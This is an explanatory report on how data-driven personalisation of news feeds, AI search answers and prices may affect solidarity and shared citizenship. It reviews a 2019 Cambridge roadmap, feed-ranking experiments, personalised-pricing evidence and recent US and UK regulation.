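# Digital personalisation versus solidarity and shared citizenship

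## What the 2019 roadmap says about personalisation and solidarity

Digital personalisation means using data about a person to choose the information, service or price they get. For example, a news app may order its stories by what each reader has clicked on, and a car insurer may set the premium by how hard a driver brakes. People find what suits them with less effort, and organisations waste less on those who have no use for what they offer. The worry is that citizens who read different news, pay different prices and carry their own risks may see less reason to keep up arrangements that serve everybody.

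*Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (2019) presents that worry as one of four "tensions" between what data-driven technology offers and what societies value. Its authors, Jess Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova, Kanta Dihal and Stephen Cave, worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a University of Cambridge research centre. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust that funds social research, commissioned the work to inform the strategy of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which the foundation had just set up to study data and AI. The report is a roadmap for other people's research. The team reviewed more than 100 academic papers, along with policy documents and press articles, and held three workshops of at least twenty experts each, but made no measurements of their own. Their main statement on personalisation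 and solidarity is two paragraphs long.

### Tensions instead of principles

The 2019 roadmap starts from a criticism of existing principles for AI. By 2018 companies, professional bodies and a parliamentary committee had all published similar lists, which held that AI should serve the common good, harm nobody, and respect fairness, privacy and autonomy. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper by four of the roadmap's five authors, argues that phrases such as "the benefit of humanity" win agreement because they commit nobody to very much. More specific principles conflict with each other. A House of Lords committee had held that no AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life should go into use unless it can fully explain its decisions. Yet some diagnostic software is more accurate than doctors and cannot give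 such an explanation, and the committee's rule does not help a hospital that wants both to explain its decisions and to save lives. Cave repeated the point in the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*, adding that vague lists can distract from measures with "real bite, like regulation".

The 2019 roadmap proposes studying conflicts between values directly. In the companion paper, Whittlestone and colleagues define a tension as any conflict between important values or goals in which it appears necessary to give up one to get the other. The word "appears" allows for conflicts that turn out, on inspection, not to require this. Tensions arise from particular uses of technology rather than from the values in the abstract. For example, efficiency conflicts with privacy when a service needs personal data to become efficient. Besides the tension between personalisation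 and solidarity, the roadmap sets accurate prediction against fair and equal treatment, better services against privacy and control over one's own information, and the convenience of automation against self-actualisation and dignity. It calls two of the four tensions societal, and describes the one between accuracy and fairness as already widely discussed and the one between personalisation and solidarity as less so.

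### The argument from uncertainty

The roadmap starts with the benefits of personalisation. Companies and governments infer people's characteristics and preferences from personal data and tailor messages, options and services to them. Whittlestone and colleagues see this as an end to crude "one size fits all" provision, with large potential gains for health and well-being. *Solidarity in Practice II* (2017), a chapter of the book on solidarity that the roadmap cites here, gives a medical example. Doctors can group patients by characteristics such as a genetic marker that influences their response to a drug, which benefits patients who would respond badly to it.

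Whittlestone and colleagues see personalisation as a threat to citizenship and solidarity, which they call the guiding ideals of democracy and the welfare state. They list education, healthcare, security, housing, basic sustenance and public information as goods that societies promise to all citizens, whether or not they can pay. They argue that these promises depend on "genuine uncertainty" about who will fall ill, lose a job or suffer in some other way. People who cannot tell whether they will be among the unlucky have a self-interested reason to pay into a common fund, and finer prediction removes that reason for those it identifies as safe.

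The roadmap credits the EDPS Ethics Advisory Group (2018), which advised the European Union's data protection supervisor on ethics, with drawing attention to the question. The group had made a similar argument, describing a move from a "risk society" to a "scored society". Institutions in a risk society use probability to pool people with the same level of risk and work out what compensation will cost, while in a scored society algorithms allow them to assign actual costs to each individual. The group thought that this put in doubt the role of solidarity in the face of uncertainty, and it gave behavioural profiling in insurance as an example.

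Whittlestone and colleagues give only one illustration, which they label hypothetical and which also concerns insurance. A company sells a personalised insurance scheme. Its algorithm, trained on rich data, distinguishes between people so finely that it can forecast their future medical, educational and care needs. The scheme succeeds because customers get fully individualised treatment that suits them better than what they had before. Publicly funded services then weaken, because advantaged people no longer see why they should support those with greater needs.

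Nobody in the insurance story behaves badly. The customers are right to be pleased, and the harm falls on people who never bought the product. The roadmap describes the same pattern in an algorithm that advises individuals against vaccination, which seriously harms everyone's health. But the insurance story omits a step. Public services are funded largely by taxes, which satisfied customers of a private insurer still owe. For the services to weaken, advantaged people would have to vote for cuts or win the right to opt out. The damage therefore depends on political decisions, and testing the claim requires evidence about what people vote for and what they are willing to pay. The story also combines using prediction to tailor treatment with using it to tailor insurance. A public health service could use data to choose each patient's drug while still funding all treatment collectively.

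It is also unclear how much support for solidarity depends on people's uncertainty about their own risks. Many states pay for the care of people born with severe disabilities, even though the taxpayers who fund it already know they were not born with one. Some may be thinking of children they have yet to have, but it seems unlikely that self-protection is the whole explanation. If it is only part of the explanation, better prediction would weaken public commitments without necessarily ending them.

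### Where information and prices come in

Most of this reasoning is about risk, but Whittlestone and colleagues also mention information twice. They include "public information" alongside healthcare and housing in a list of goods owed to citizens. They also ask, as a research question, whether people who reject personalisation fear "no longer sharing the same informational sphere" as other members of society, or worry more that tailoring gives organisations the power to manipulate them.

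These fears are different, because an honest news service could still split its audience into groups that know different things, and a propagandist can tell everyone the same lie. The argument from uncertainty does not obviously apply to either fear, since people do not share news as a precaution against loss. Both need a different argument, roughly that citizens who decide things together need some facts in common. The roadmap hints at this argument when it mentions the public sphere, but does not spell it out.

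Prices get even less attention. The roadmap refers to tailored "options" and the companion paper to tailored "offers", but neither discusses what happens when neighbours pay different amounts for the same thing. Even in the insurance story, the company individualises treatment, and personalised premiums are not mentioned. Extending the tension between personalisation and solidarity to prices is reasonable, but it goes beyond both texts.

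### Solidarity and citizenship

The 2019 roadmap defines neither personalisation nor solidarity. It lists both among the concepts that still needed clarifying, and for solidarity it points to the work of Barbara Prainsack and Alena Buyx. In *What is Solidarity?*, Prainsack and Buyx (2017) define solidarity as "enacted commitments to accept costs to assist others" in whom a person recognises a relevant similarity, so sympathy that involves no such costs does not count. They stress "enacted" and treat solidarity primarily as something people do, whereas most scholars had treated it as a value, a feeling or an obligation.

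The similarity can be slight. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Solidarity* (2011), which contains an earlier version of the definition, gives the example of an air traveller who sees that the passenger in the next seat will also miss a connection because of the same delay. Solidarity can then develop into group habits, and later into contracts and institutions, which bind people more tightly. A tax-funded health service is a form of institutional solidarity, and it does not require taxpayers to feel anything in particular about patients.

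A University of Vienna summary of their work includes shared risk among the similarities that can count, which strengthens the roadmap's argument. If people help one another because they face the same risk, software that shows them their risks differ removes the similarity they were acting on. But other similarities remain. Two people with very different chances of heart disease may still share a town, a trade or a country, and may keep paying for each other for that reason.

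Citizenship is equal membership of a political community, with shared entitlements and a part in shared decisions. It is a status that a person can hold without doing anything for anyone else. Solidarity is a practice that can extend across borders and, unlike citizens' claims on each other, need not be mutual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy* describes a donor who wires money to a charity working in a city after an earthquake. The donor acts in solidarity with a victim there even if the victim would never do the same in return.

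Personalisation could damage solidarity but not shared citizenship, or the reverse. Every citizen might keep the same formal right to healthcare while healthy people vote to reduce the care it covers, in which case solidarity would fail first. Or people might keep paying for one another's hospitals but follow such different news that they can no longer argue about the same facts. That would damage the part of citizenship that involves making decisions together.

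### Three kinds of dilemma

Whittlestone and colleagues argue that the right response to a conflict between values depends on how deep the conflict is. In a true dilemma, the act that serves one value damages the other. Their example is Antigone, who cannot both bury her brother and obey the king. Ingenuity cannot resolve such a conflict, so a society has to choose how much of each value it wants. They recommend making that choice through inclusive public deliberation, in which small groups of citizens work through a controversy with help from experts and moderators. In a dilemma in practice, the conflict comes from current limits of technology, time or money, as when the most accurate algorithms are also the hardest to understand. A society can use the technology now and accept a trade-off, hold it back and fund research that might make the trade-off unnecessary, or do some of each. In a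 false dilemma, another option already exists or could be found with more time, for instance when a company insists that privacy must be sacrificed without having studied other ways to reach its goals. The remedy is to take that option or wait for it.

The 2019 roadmap does not say which kind of dilemma personalisation and solidarity present. It asks whether societies can have the benefits of personalisation without undermining solidarity, and the answer could differ within a single product, such as insurance. If knowing who is at low risk is enough to make people unwilling to pool their risks, the dilemma is true, because the forecasts that improve treatment also undermine solidarity. If the harm comes only from using forecasts to set premiums, the dilemma is false, because a legislature can forbid that use and still allow the medical one.

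Where a real trade-off remains, an economist would normally use cost-benefit analysis, which converts every gain and loss to one scale and compares the totals. Whittlestone and colleagues accept that it can inform the decision, since the procedure is transparent and produces useful data, but they reject it as the whole answer. They argue that it is technocratic, that values are vague and resist measurement, and that the figures can conceal contested judgements. They add that putting a price on a good can change people's attitude to it. That objection seems especially strong for solidarity, because asking people what payment would persuade them to leave a common fund already invites them to treat membership as a purchase. Whittlestone and colleagues also deny that anyone can infer people's values from their market behaviour, so high sales of personalised insurance would not show that the buyers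 had stopped caring about public insurance.

Deliberation also has limits. The roadmap concedes that any public consultation captures opinion at one moment, and attitudes to personalisation may shift. A citizens' panel would also need to know how much a given amount of personalisation reduces solidarity, and nobody could have told it that in 2019.

### From open questions to a testable claim

Whittlestone and colleagues pose research questions that are mostly about that missing knowledge. They ask whether there are limits, in principle or in practice, to how fine-grained personalisation can become, which sectors already personalise with machine learning, and what categories those sectors use. They also ask what evidence there is that personalisation substantially changes attitudes or behaviour, including consumer behaviour and voting. They doubt that many of the headline claims about Cambridge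 Analytica, a firm known for targeting political messages by psychological profile, would survive technical scrutiny. Other questions concern where people welcome personalisation and where they find it "creepy", and whether this depends on the size of the personal benefit or differs between health, entertainment and political advertising.

Several of these questions concern the power of the technology, and several concern what people think of it. The insurance story depends on whether personalisation makes people less willing to support public services, but on this the roadmap contains only a general call for scholarship on democracy and the welfare state.

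The claim can be tested as a sequence of three causal steps. Data allow organisations to distinguish between people who used to look alike, those people then receive different information, prices or premiums, and support for common provision falls as these differences grow. Any step can fail even if the others hold. The predictions may be too poor to distinguish between people, the law may stop an insurer from acting on them, or people who know they pay less than their neighbours may still vote to fund the hospital they share.

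## Personalised feeds, news and shared public information

The 2019 roadmap mentioned the fear that citizens would stop sharing an informational sphere, but did not describe the software that might cause this. Large social networks and many news apps use recommender systems, which select and order items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. Whether this harms citizenship depends on how much people's feeds differ and whether the differences change what people know or how they see one another.

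### How software ranks a feed

The software first gathers candidate posts. X (2026), formerly Twitter, says it draws them from accounts the user follows and from others the user does not. Models trained on past behaviour then estimate how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists many such predictions, including whether a user will click "Show more". To predict whether someone will skip a video channel, Facebook uses signals including how often that person has engaged with sports content in the past 30 days.

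Each kind of response has a weight. The software multiplies every probability by its weight, adds up the products and sorts the candidates by the total:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Twitter was the first major platform to publish its version of this formula. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained it in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) and noted that most major platforms use the same kind of design.

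Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 5, and two readers, Ann and Ben, support rival parties. The three posts available to the feed are a civic story about the local hospital and one partisan post from each side. Each reader has a 0.10 chance of liking the civic story and a 0.01 chance of replying to it, so it scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 for both. A post from the reader's own side scores 0.45 (like 0.20, reply 0.05), and one from the rival side scores 0.07 (like 0.02, reply 0.01).

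| Item | Ann's score | Ben's score | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civic story | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Post from Ann's side | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Post from Ben's side | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

Ann and Ben see no items in common if the screen has room for only one, but both also see the civic story if there is room for two. The overlap therefore depends on how far they scroll as well as on the ranking.

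If Ann and Ben both saw the same two-item feed, ranked by average score, it would show the two partisan posts and still leave out the civic story. Personalising a feed and rewarding engagement are therefore separate choices. In this example, personalisation gives the readers different feeds, and rewarding engagement ranks the civic story lower.

Researchers cannot tell from published code how large either effect is in practice. Narayanan pointed out that Twitter could not release its trained models or the data behind them without violating users' privacy, so outsiders cannot rerun the ranking for a given person. Researchers have to run experiments or audits instead.

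### Four outcomes behind one phrase

People who worry about "filter bubbles", a term from Eli Pariser's 2011 book of that name, often have different harms in mind. One is that a person sees few topics or viewpoints. Another is that people see less of the same news. Either can happen without the other. If everyone in a town reads only the same front page, they all see the same news but a narrow range of it, while two people with wide-ranging feeds may have no story in common.

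Political attitudes are distinct from affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Surveys usually measure this gap by asking people to rate both sides from 0 to 100. Someone can become more conservative about immigration, for example, without liking opponents any less.

The argument that citizens need some facts in common concerns how much their information overlaps. Affective polarisation, meaning dislike of opposing parties and their supporters, is more relevant to solidarity, because people may be less willing to make sacrifices for fellow citizens they dislike. That link is plausible, but a survey of feelings towards parties does not test it.

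### What the software selects and what readers choose

Personalised ranking helps people find what interests them when there is far too much to read, although the gain can be modest. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of records from a mobile news app with 1,583 user profiles. In 11.29% of cases, the day's recommended list contained the article a user clicked, compared with 9.13% for a baseline matched by date. Many clicks came through other routes, such as headline modules and category tabs.

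Park also found that users' clicks covered a narrower range of news categories than the lists did, even when the comparison used equal numbers of items. Much of the narrowing in this app therefore came from readers. However, the categories were subjects, not political viewpoints, so a varied list might still have favoured one political side.

Automated accounts allow researchers to hold user behaviour constant. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 of them for *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. Each account first searched for videos on its assigned interests, then watched, liked and bookmarked whatever matched and skipped the rest. For accounts assigned both cooking and a contested topic, matching videos soon made up about 70% of the feed. Accounts assigned one side of US politics received mostly videos from that side. On accounts that started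 with climate change or vaccination, those videos gave way to cooking videos, which the accounts also watched. TikTok's software can evidently show a user mostly one side's politics, but it does not narrow the feed this way for every contested subject, and few people follow their interests as strictly as these accounts did.

On a real platform, readers' choices also change what the software offers next. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) studied this loop with 1,534 Americans. On each of four topics, participants chose one of ten articles about the same event and could then like or share it. Some saw a common ranking based on everyone's clicks, while others saw a ranking based only on clicks, likes and shares from people on their part of the political spectrum, with each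 like or share counting as a hundred extra clicks.

Centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 under the common ranking, but under the personalised ranking they fell to 3.9 for people on the left and 5.5 for people on the right. Clicks on extreme articles from the participant's own side rose by about 20%. People with extreme views liked and shared more, so the articles they chose moved up the list and became more visible to moderates.

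The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together, and D'Ignazi and colleagues separated their effects only in simulations. There, personalisation widened the gap between what the left and the right clicked more than the reward did. The study measured clicks, not opinions. All ten articles covered one event, so participants on both sides at least learned that it had happened.

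### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested directly how the feed affects political opinions. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Before the experiment 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so random assignment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

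Switching on X's algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, which suggests that the feed worked as X intended. It also moved views on policy and current events to the right by about 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the sample to roughly the 55th percentile. For example, negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 7.4 percentage points more common among people who switched to the algorithm than among those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party loyalty.

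Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and liberal posts about 3% more often. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts and sees their posts.

This would help explain a result from the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one and found no detectable change in polarisation or political attitudes, although the users engaged less and saw different political content. Those users had already spent time with the algorithm, and the accounts it had led them to may have stayed in their feeds, so the result does not show that feed algorithms are politically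 harmless. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, and so also lost the accounts the algorithm had led them to, did find some political effects, including lower polarisation in 2018.

This explanation is uncertain. Only about 1,200 people in the X experiment started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The result also comes from one platform in one summer, under an owner whose preferences may have affected the ranking.

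The X experiment is also stronger evidence of persuasion than of fragmentation. X's algorithm raised the share of political posts that were conservative for Democrats, Republicans and independents, though it also showed each side more of its own activists. The experiment did not compare personalised news with common news, because even the chronological feed depended on whom each user chose to follow.

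Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feeds and 11.3% of the algorithmic ones, which Gauthier and colleagues estimate as a fall of 58%. News organisations usually write for a broad public, so showing fewer of their posts probably leaves users with less in common, but the researchers did not measure how much users' feeds overlapped.

### Rankings meant to reduce hostility

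If a ranking can change opinions, a different ranking might improve relations between political sides. "Bridging" systems favour posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. A simple version sorts posts by the lower of Ann's and Ben's scores, which puts the civic story first, with 0.15 against 0.07 for each partisan post.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to the platforms' usual ranking on real Facebook, Reddit and X feeds around the 2024 US election. The researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts. In a six-month experiment, they randomly assigned 9,386 people to the usual ranking or to one of the alternatives.

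Two of the rankings moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth recommended posts that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties. The fifth, Add News, inserted stories from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings, matched to the user's interests.

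Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two sides narrowed by 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. American polarisation has grown by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth. Participants felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. Their trust in people generally, probably the closest of these measures to solidarity, rose by 1.7 points out of 100. However, people who trust strangers won't necessarily agree to pay for their care, and the researchers found no significant change in empathy between the parties.

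The rankings did not improve knowledge of the news. Even Add News, which could fill up to 15% of a feed with news, had no significant effect on knowledge, although it reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations. Showing people reliable reporting evidently does not ensure that they learn more. Add News also matched stories to personal interests, so it showed different users different stories and would not necessarily have created common knowledge even if everyone had read them.

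Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Add News and the stereotype-challenging ranking accounted for most of this decline. The commercial effect was less clear, since daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such rankings, partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on phones. Creators might also write less divisive posts if those reached more readers. These predictions are reasonable, but only a platform-wide trial could confirm them. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also offers an explanation for the Meta results, which is that the 2020 studies tested other changes, such as chronological order and fewer reshared posts, and did not try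 to promote bridging content. This is compatible with the explanation based on followed accounts, since removing an algorithm may have little effect once people have chosen whom to follow, while adding material they would not have chosen may have more.

Letting users adjust their own feeds is a different remedy, with a less predictable effect. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) reports a small 2021 study of 102 Americans. Half could see what a news recommender had inferred about their politics and interests, and could change it with sliders. The display made people more aware that their news was one-sided, and many moved away from the extremes. Others used the sliders to get more extreme articles, and the political diversity of the recommendations fell both with and without the sliders. Such controls give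 users more autonomy, but no reason to choose what their neighbours are reading.

### AI answers and common topics

AI search tools now answer many questions about the news with a written summary. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised test of such answers that The Washington Post ran on its website in October and November 2024. The test covered 37,561 readers who used the site's search. One group saw an ordinary list of articles, while the other saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that drew on the newspaper's archive and cited up to five articles.

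The researchers used software to sort articles into 58 topics and treated the 14 that reached the most readers in the ordinary-search group as shared information. Consumption of these topics was 69% higher per reader in the group with AI answers. The average reader's consumption was also more varied, equivalent to reading 5.55 topics equally, up from 4.58, and the ten most popular topics made up a smaller share of the total.

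Both could happen because readers received 82% more information overall. The common topics grew in absolute terms, while their share of all consumption fell slightly, from about 50% to 46%. People can therefore have more in common while also reading more that others don't.

The size of the gain in shared information depends heavily on how AI answers are counted. They supplied 98% of the increase, and the main measure treats each answer on the screen as equal to an opened article. But answers are much shorter than articles. They added an average of 126 words per reader, compared with 1,827 words in the articles that the same group opened. If an answer counts as half an article, the gain falls to about 35%.

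With AI answers, common topics reached more readers only if the answers themselves are counted. Counting only opened articles, these topics reached 35.1% of readers with AI answers and 36.9% of those without. Including the answers raises the share of readers reached with AI answers to 55.4%. These readers spent 58% more time on search pages, so they probably read some of what appeared there, but the records don't show how much.

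People who read about the same topic, such as immigration, may still learn different things from different articles, and Lee and colleagues caution that their measure does not show that people share facts or viewpoints. They did not preregister their comparisons, but the main results held when they changed the definition of common topics or excluded politics.

The test is weaker evidence about personalisation than its results might suggest, because Lee and colleagues describe answers built from a reader's query and the articles retrieved for it, and mention no tailoring to the reader's history. All the answers also drew on one newspaper's reporting. Under those conditions, replacing a list of links with a summary may well increase common ground, because people who ask similar questions receive similar material.

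Chatbots that remember their users could work differently. If Ann and Ben both ask why the local hospital is closing, a chatbot that knows their politics might emphasise government cuts for one and bad management for the other. It might equally give both the same facts and adjust only the level of detail. The Washington Post test cannot distinguish these possibilities, because that would require putting the same question to a chatbot with different user histories and comparing the facts in its answers.

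## Personalised prices

People in the same place have usually shared prices as well as news, and shoppers expect their neighbours to pay the same shelf price as they do. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, charges people different prices for the same product based on data about them. Whether this harms buyers depends on which of them the seller can tell apart, and is a separate question from whether it harms solidarity.

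### From data to a price

The seller wants to know each shopper's willingness to pay, the most that person would give for the product. Nobody can observe this directly, so the seller estimates it. One method is to vary prices at random for a while, record who buys, and train a model to predict purchases from the price and from facts about the shopper, such as location or past orders. For each new shopper the software then compares possible prices:

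expected profit = (price − cost) × probability that this shopper buys at that price

Suppose a product costs £2 to supply. A shopper who rarely looks elsewhere has a 50% chance of buying at £7 and a 40% chance at £10. The expected profit is £2.50 at the lower price and £3.20 at the higher one, so the software sets the price at £10. Another shopper, who compares shops, has a 60% chance of buying at £7 and a 20% chance at £10. The expected profits are then £3.00 and £1.60, so this shopper sees £7.

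The seller can also leave the list price alone and send the second shopper a £3 coupon, or change the order in which products appear. Durbin's *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026) reports a hypothetical example from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. A shop infers that a customer is a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. The price of each thermometer stays the same, but the customer will probably spend more.

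Prices also vary for reasons other than a customer's willingness to pay. A taxi app may charge more when it rains, but the increase is the same for everyone who wants a similar ride from the same street at that moment. Other prices depend on the cost of serving a customer, as when a courier charges more for a remote address or an insurer for a higher expected loss. A single price can reflect both cost and willingness to pay. For example, an insurer might start from expected loss and then add a charge for customers who seem unlikely to leave.

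### Who gains when prices differ

Three buyers value a product at £10, £7 and £4, and each unit costs £2 to make. If the seller must set one price, £7 is the most profitable. Two people buy, and the seller makes £10 in total, compared with £8 at a price of £10 and £6 at a price of £4. The first buyer gains £3 by paying £7 for something they value at £10. The table compares this with the outcome when data allow the seller to charge different prices.

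| What the seller can tell | Who buys | Profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so one price of £7 | The £10 and £7 buyers | £10 | £3 |
| Each buyer's exact valuation | All three | £15 | £0 |
| The £4 buyer from the other two | All three | £12 | £3 |
| The £10 buyer from the other two | The £10 and £7 buyers | £13 | £0 |

Personalised pricing can widen access or merely transfer money, depending on which buyers the seller can identify. If the seller can pick out only the £4 buyer, that person pays £4 and the others still pay £7, so one more person gets the product and no one is worse off. If the seller can pick out only the £10 buyer, that person pays £10. The price for the other two stays at £7, because selling to one of them at £7 earns £5, while selling to both at £4 earns £4. The £4 buyer still goes without, and the only change is that the £10 buyer pays the seller £3 more.

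The example has only one seller. If rivals sell the same product for £7, the £10 buyer can go to them. But competition does not always protect buyers. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) cites work by the economists Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who found that buyers can do worse when only some companies can personalise prices than when all or none can.

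### Evidence of actual use

The best-known field experiment confirms that personalised pricing can raise profit. For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra worked with ZipRecruiter, a website that sells recruitment services to employers. The company quoted randomly chosen monthly prices to new business customers. The researchers used the results to build personalised prices, which they tested in a second experiment. Personalisation raised expected profit by 86% compared with the $99 the company had been charging. Most of that gain came from correcting a price that was too low. A better single price would have raised profit by 55%, and personalisation raised it a further 19% from that higher level.

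More than 60% of customers did better under personalised prices than under the best single price, but customers as a group were worse off, because those who paid more lost more in total than the others gained. In simulations, giving the seller more detailed data sometimes helped customers and sometimes hurt them, much as in the three-buyer example. The experiment shows that personalised pricing is feasible and profitable for one company. It does not show how common the practice is, and because the customers were businesses, it provides little evidence about poor households.

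The FTC studied firms that supply retailers with pricing tools and published preliminary findings in January 2025. Durbin reports that it found grocers, clothing companies and other retailers using these firms to help individualise online prices, with data including location, browsing history and how long items stayed in a shopper's online basket. The findings are evidence that retailers buy the tools, but they don't show how many shoppers paid a different price as a result, or how large the differences were. In August 2026 the FTC still described the extent of personalised pricing as "not well understood".

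In tests made public in December 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative had volunteers look up the same products on the grocery-delivery service Instacart at the same time. The two groups found that Instacart was running pricing experiments on customers without their knowledge, according to Sundberg (2026) in *Seattle Advances Ban on Surveillance Pricing, Targeting Grocery Giants*. Some people saw prices up to 23% higher than others did for the same item in the same store. The NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing* puts the cost of such price differences at about $1,200 a year for a family of four.

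Those results show that prices differed, but a company can produce such differences by assigning prices at random, without using any information about the shopper. As an opponent of Seattle's ban told a council hearing, "Price variation is not proof of surveillance pricing" (KNKX, 2026). The $1,200 figure is also based on the assumption that a family keeps getting the higher prices, but if prices were repeatedly assigned at random, many of the differences would even out. Price tests still matter because a seller can use the results to train a personalised pricing model, as Dubé and Misra did.

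Some cases do involve personal data. Shoppers found that Target's app listed a television at $499 or $599 depending on whether they were inside a store or in its car park, according to Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a California lawsuit over its use of location, Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. Other allegations have less evidence behind them. New York's council cited a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing app charged more when a customer's phone battery was low, but Smalley notes that public evidence of wide use is limited, and many of the suspected companies deny the practice. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and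 pay, which could settle many of these questions.

### Britain's rule on loyal customers

For years, British insurers used a simple form of personalised pricing. They offered new customers low premiums for home and motor insurance, then raised the price at each renewal for people who seemed unlikely to switch. Two households with the same expected loss could pay very different amounts because one had stayed with its insurer. Since January 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers, has required them to offer renewing customers a price no higher than equivalent new customers would pay.

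Under the rule, insurers can no longer recover a first-year discount through later renewals, so loyal customers pay less and people who used to switch every year lose their bargains. In 2021 the regulator forecast that customers would save £4.2 billion over ten years. Comparing bills before and after the change cannot confirm this, because repair costs and claims pushed motor premiums up sharply soon afterwards. The rule does show that a regulator can stop insurers from using customer data to predict who will stay, while still letting them price by expected loss.

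### American law in late 2026

The FTC has no general power to ban personalised pricing. In a policy statement proposed in August 2026, it argues that hiding the practice is likely to break the existing law against unfair or deceptive conduct when customers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same price. A seller would have to disclose that the price is personalised, on what basis, and from what types of data. Telling shoppers that their price is "specially selected" would not be enough. The examples include a grocer that charges a household more for milk because several children live there, and a hotel that charges a guest more because they are travelling to a funeral. The FTC takes no position in the draft on whether such prices could be unfair even with full disclosure, and the statement would not bind the courts.

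States and cities have gone further. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey passed bans in 2026. New York State has required sellers since November 2025 to print "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". In June 2026 its legislature voted to replace that notice with a ban, the One Fair Price Act, but Smalley reported in mid-November that the governor had not signed it.

The New York State Assembly bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) covers any price that an algorithm sets, even in part, by using personal data to charge customers differently for the same thing. It exempts insurers and prices based on creditworthiness. Sellers could still give discounts to members of loyalty schemes with published terms, to people who identify themselves as belonging to groups such as veterans, pensioners and teachers, and to customers based on their past purchases from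 that seller. They would have to disclose these discounts and offer them to everyone who qualifies, and they could not infer group membership from other data. Penalties would reach $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one.

Seattle's ban, which the mayor signed in October, is narrower. According to the law firm Wiley's *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity* (2026), it applies to grocers with at least 20 locations worldwide, allows conventional loyalty schemes and widely available group discounts, and takes effect on 1 September 2027. New York City's bill covers most businesses, online and in shops, and sets fines of up to $1,000 per violation. It exempts "bona fide" discounts, including loyalty schemes and reductions for students and veterans, and makes limited exceptions for credit and insurance. The council passed it by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November.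 On 4 December, intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), which tracks the bill, still listed it as awaiting the mayor's signature.

### Would a ban take discounts from poorer buyers?

Supporters of a ban argue that shoppers lose the protection of anonymity. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that a buyer used to be "essentially anonymous when the price is set". A seller who knows that someone urgently needs a ride to hospital can exploit that need, and disclosure helps little if the person cannot wait. New York City's consumer agency therefore wants a ban.

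Trade groups reply that bans will also end discounts. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to NYC Int. 891* (2026) argues that the city's definition would cover everyday personalised discounts that make groceries more affordable. A government affairs director at Tech:NYC, which represents Amazon and Instacart among others, told The American Prospect (*New York City Wants to End Surveillance Pricing*, 2026) that companies facing lawsuits under unclear laws would stop offering loyalty discounts out of caution.

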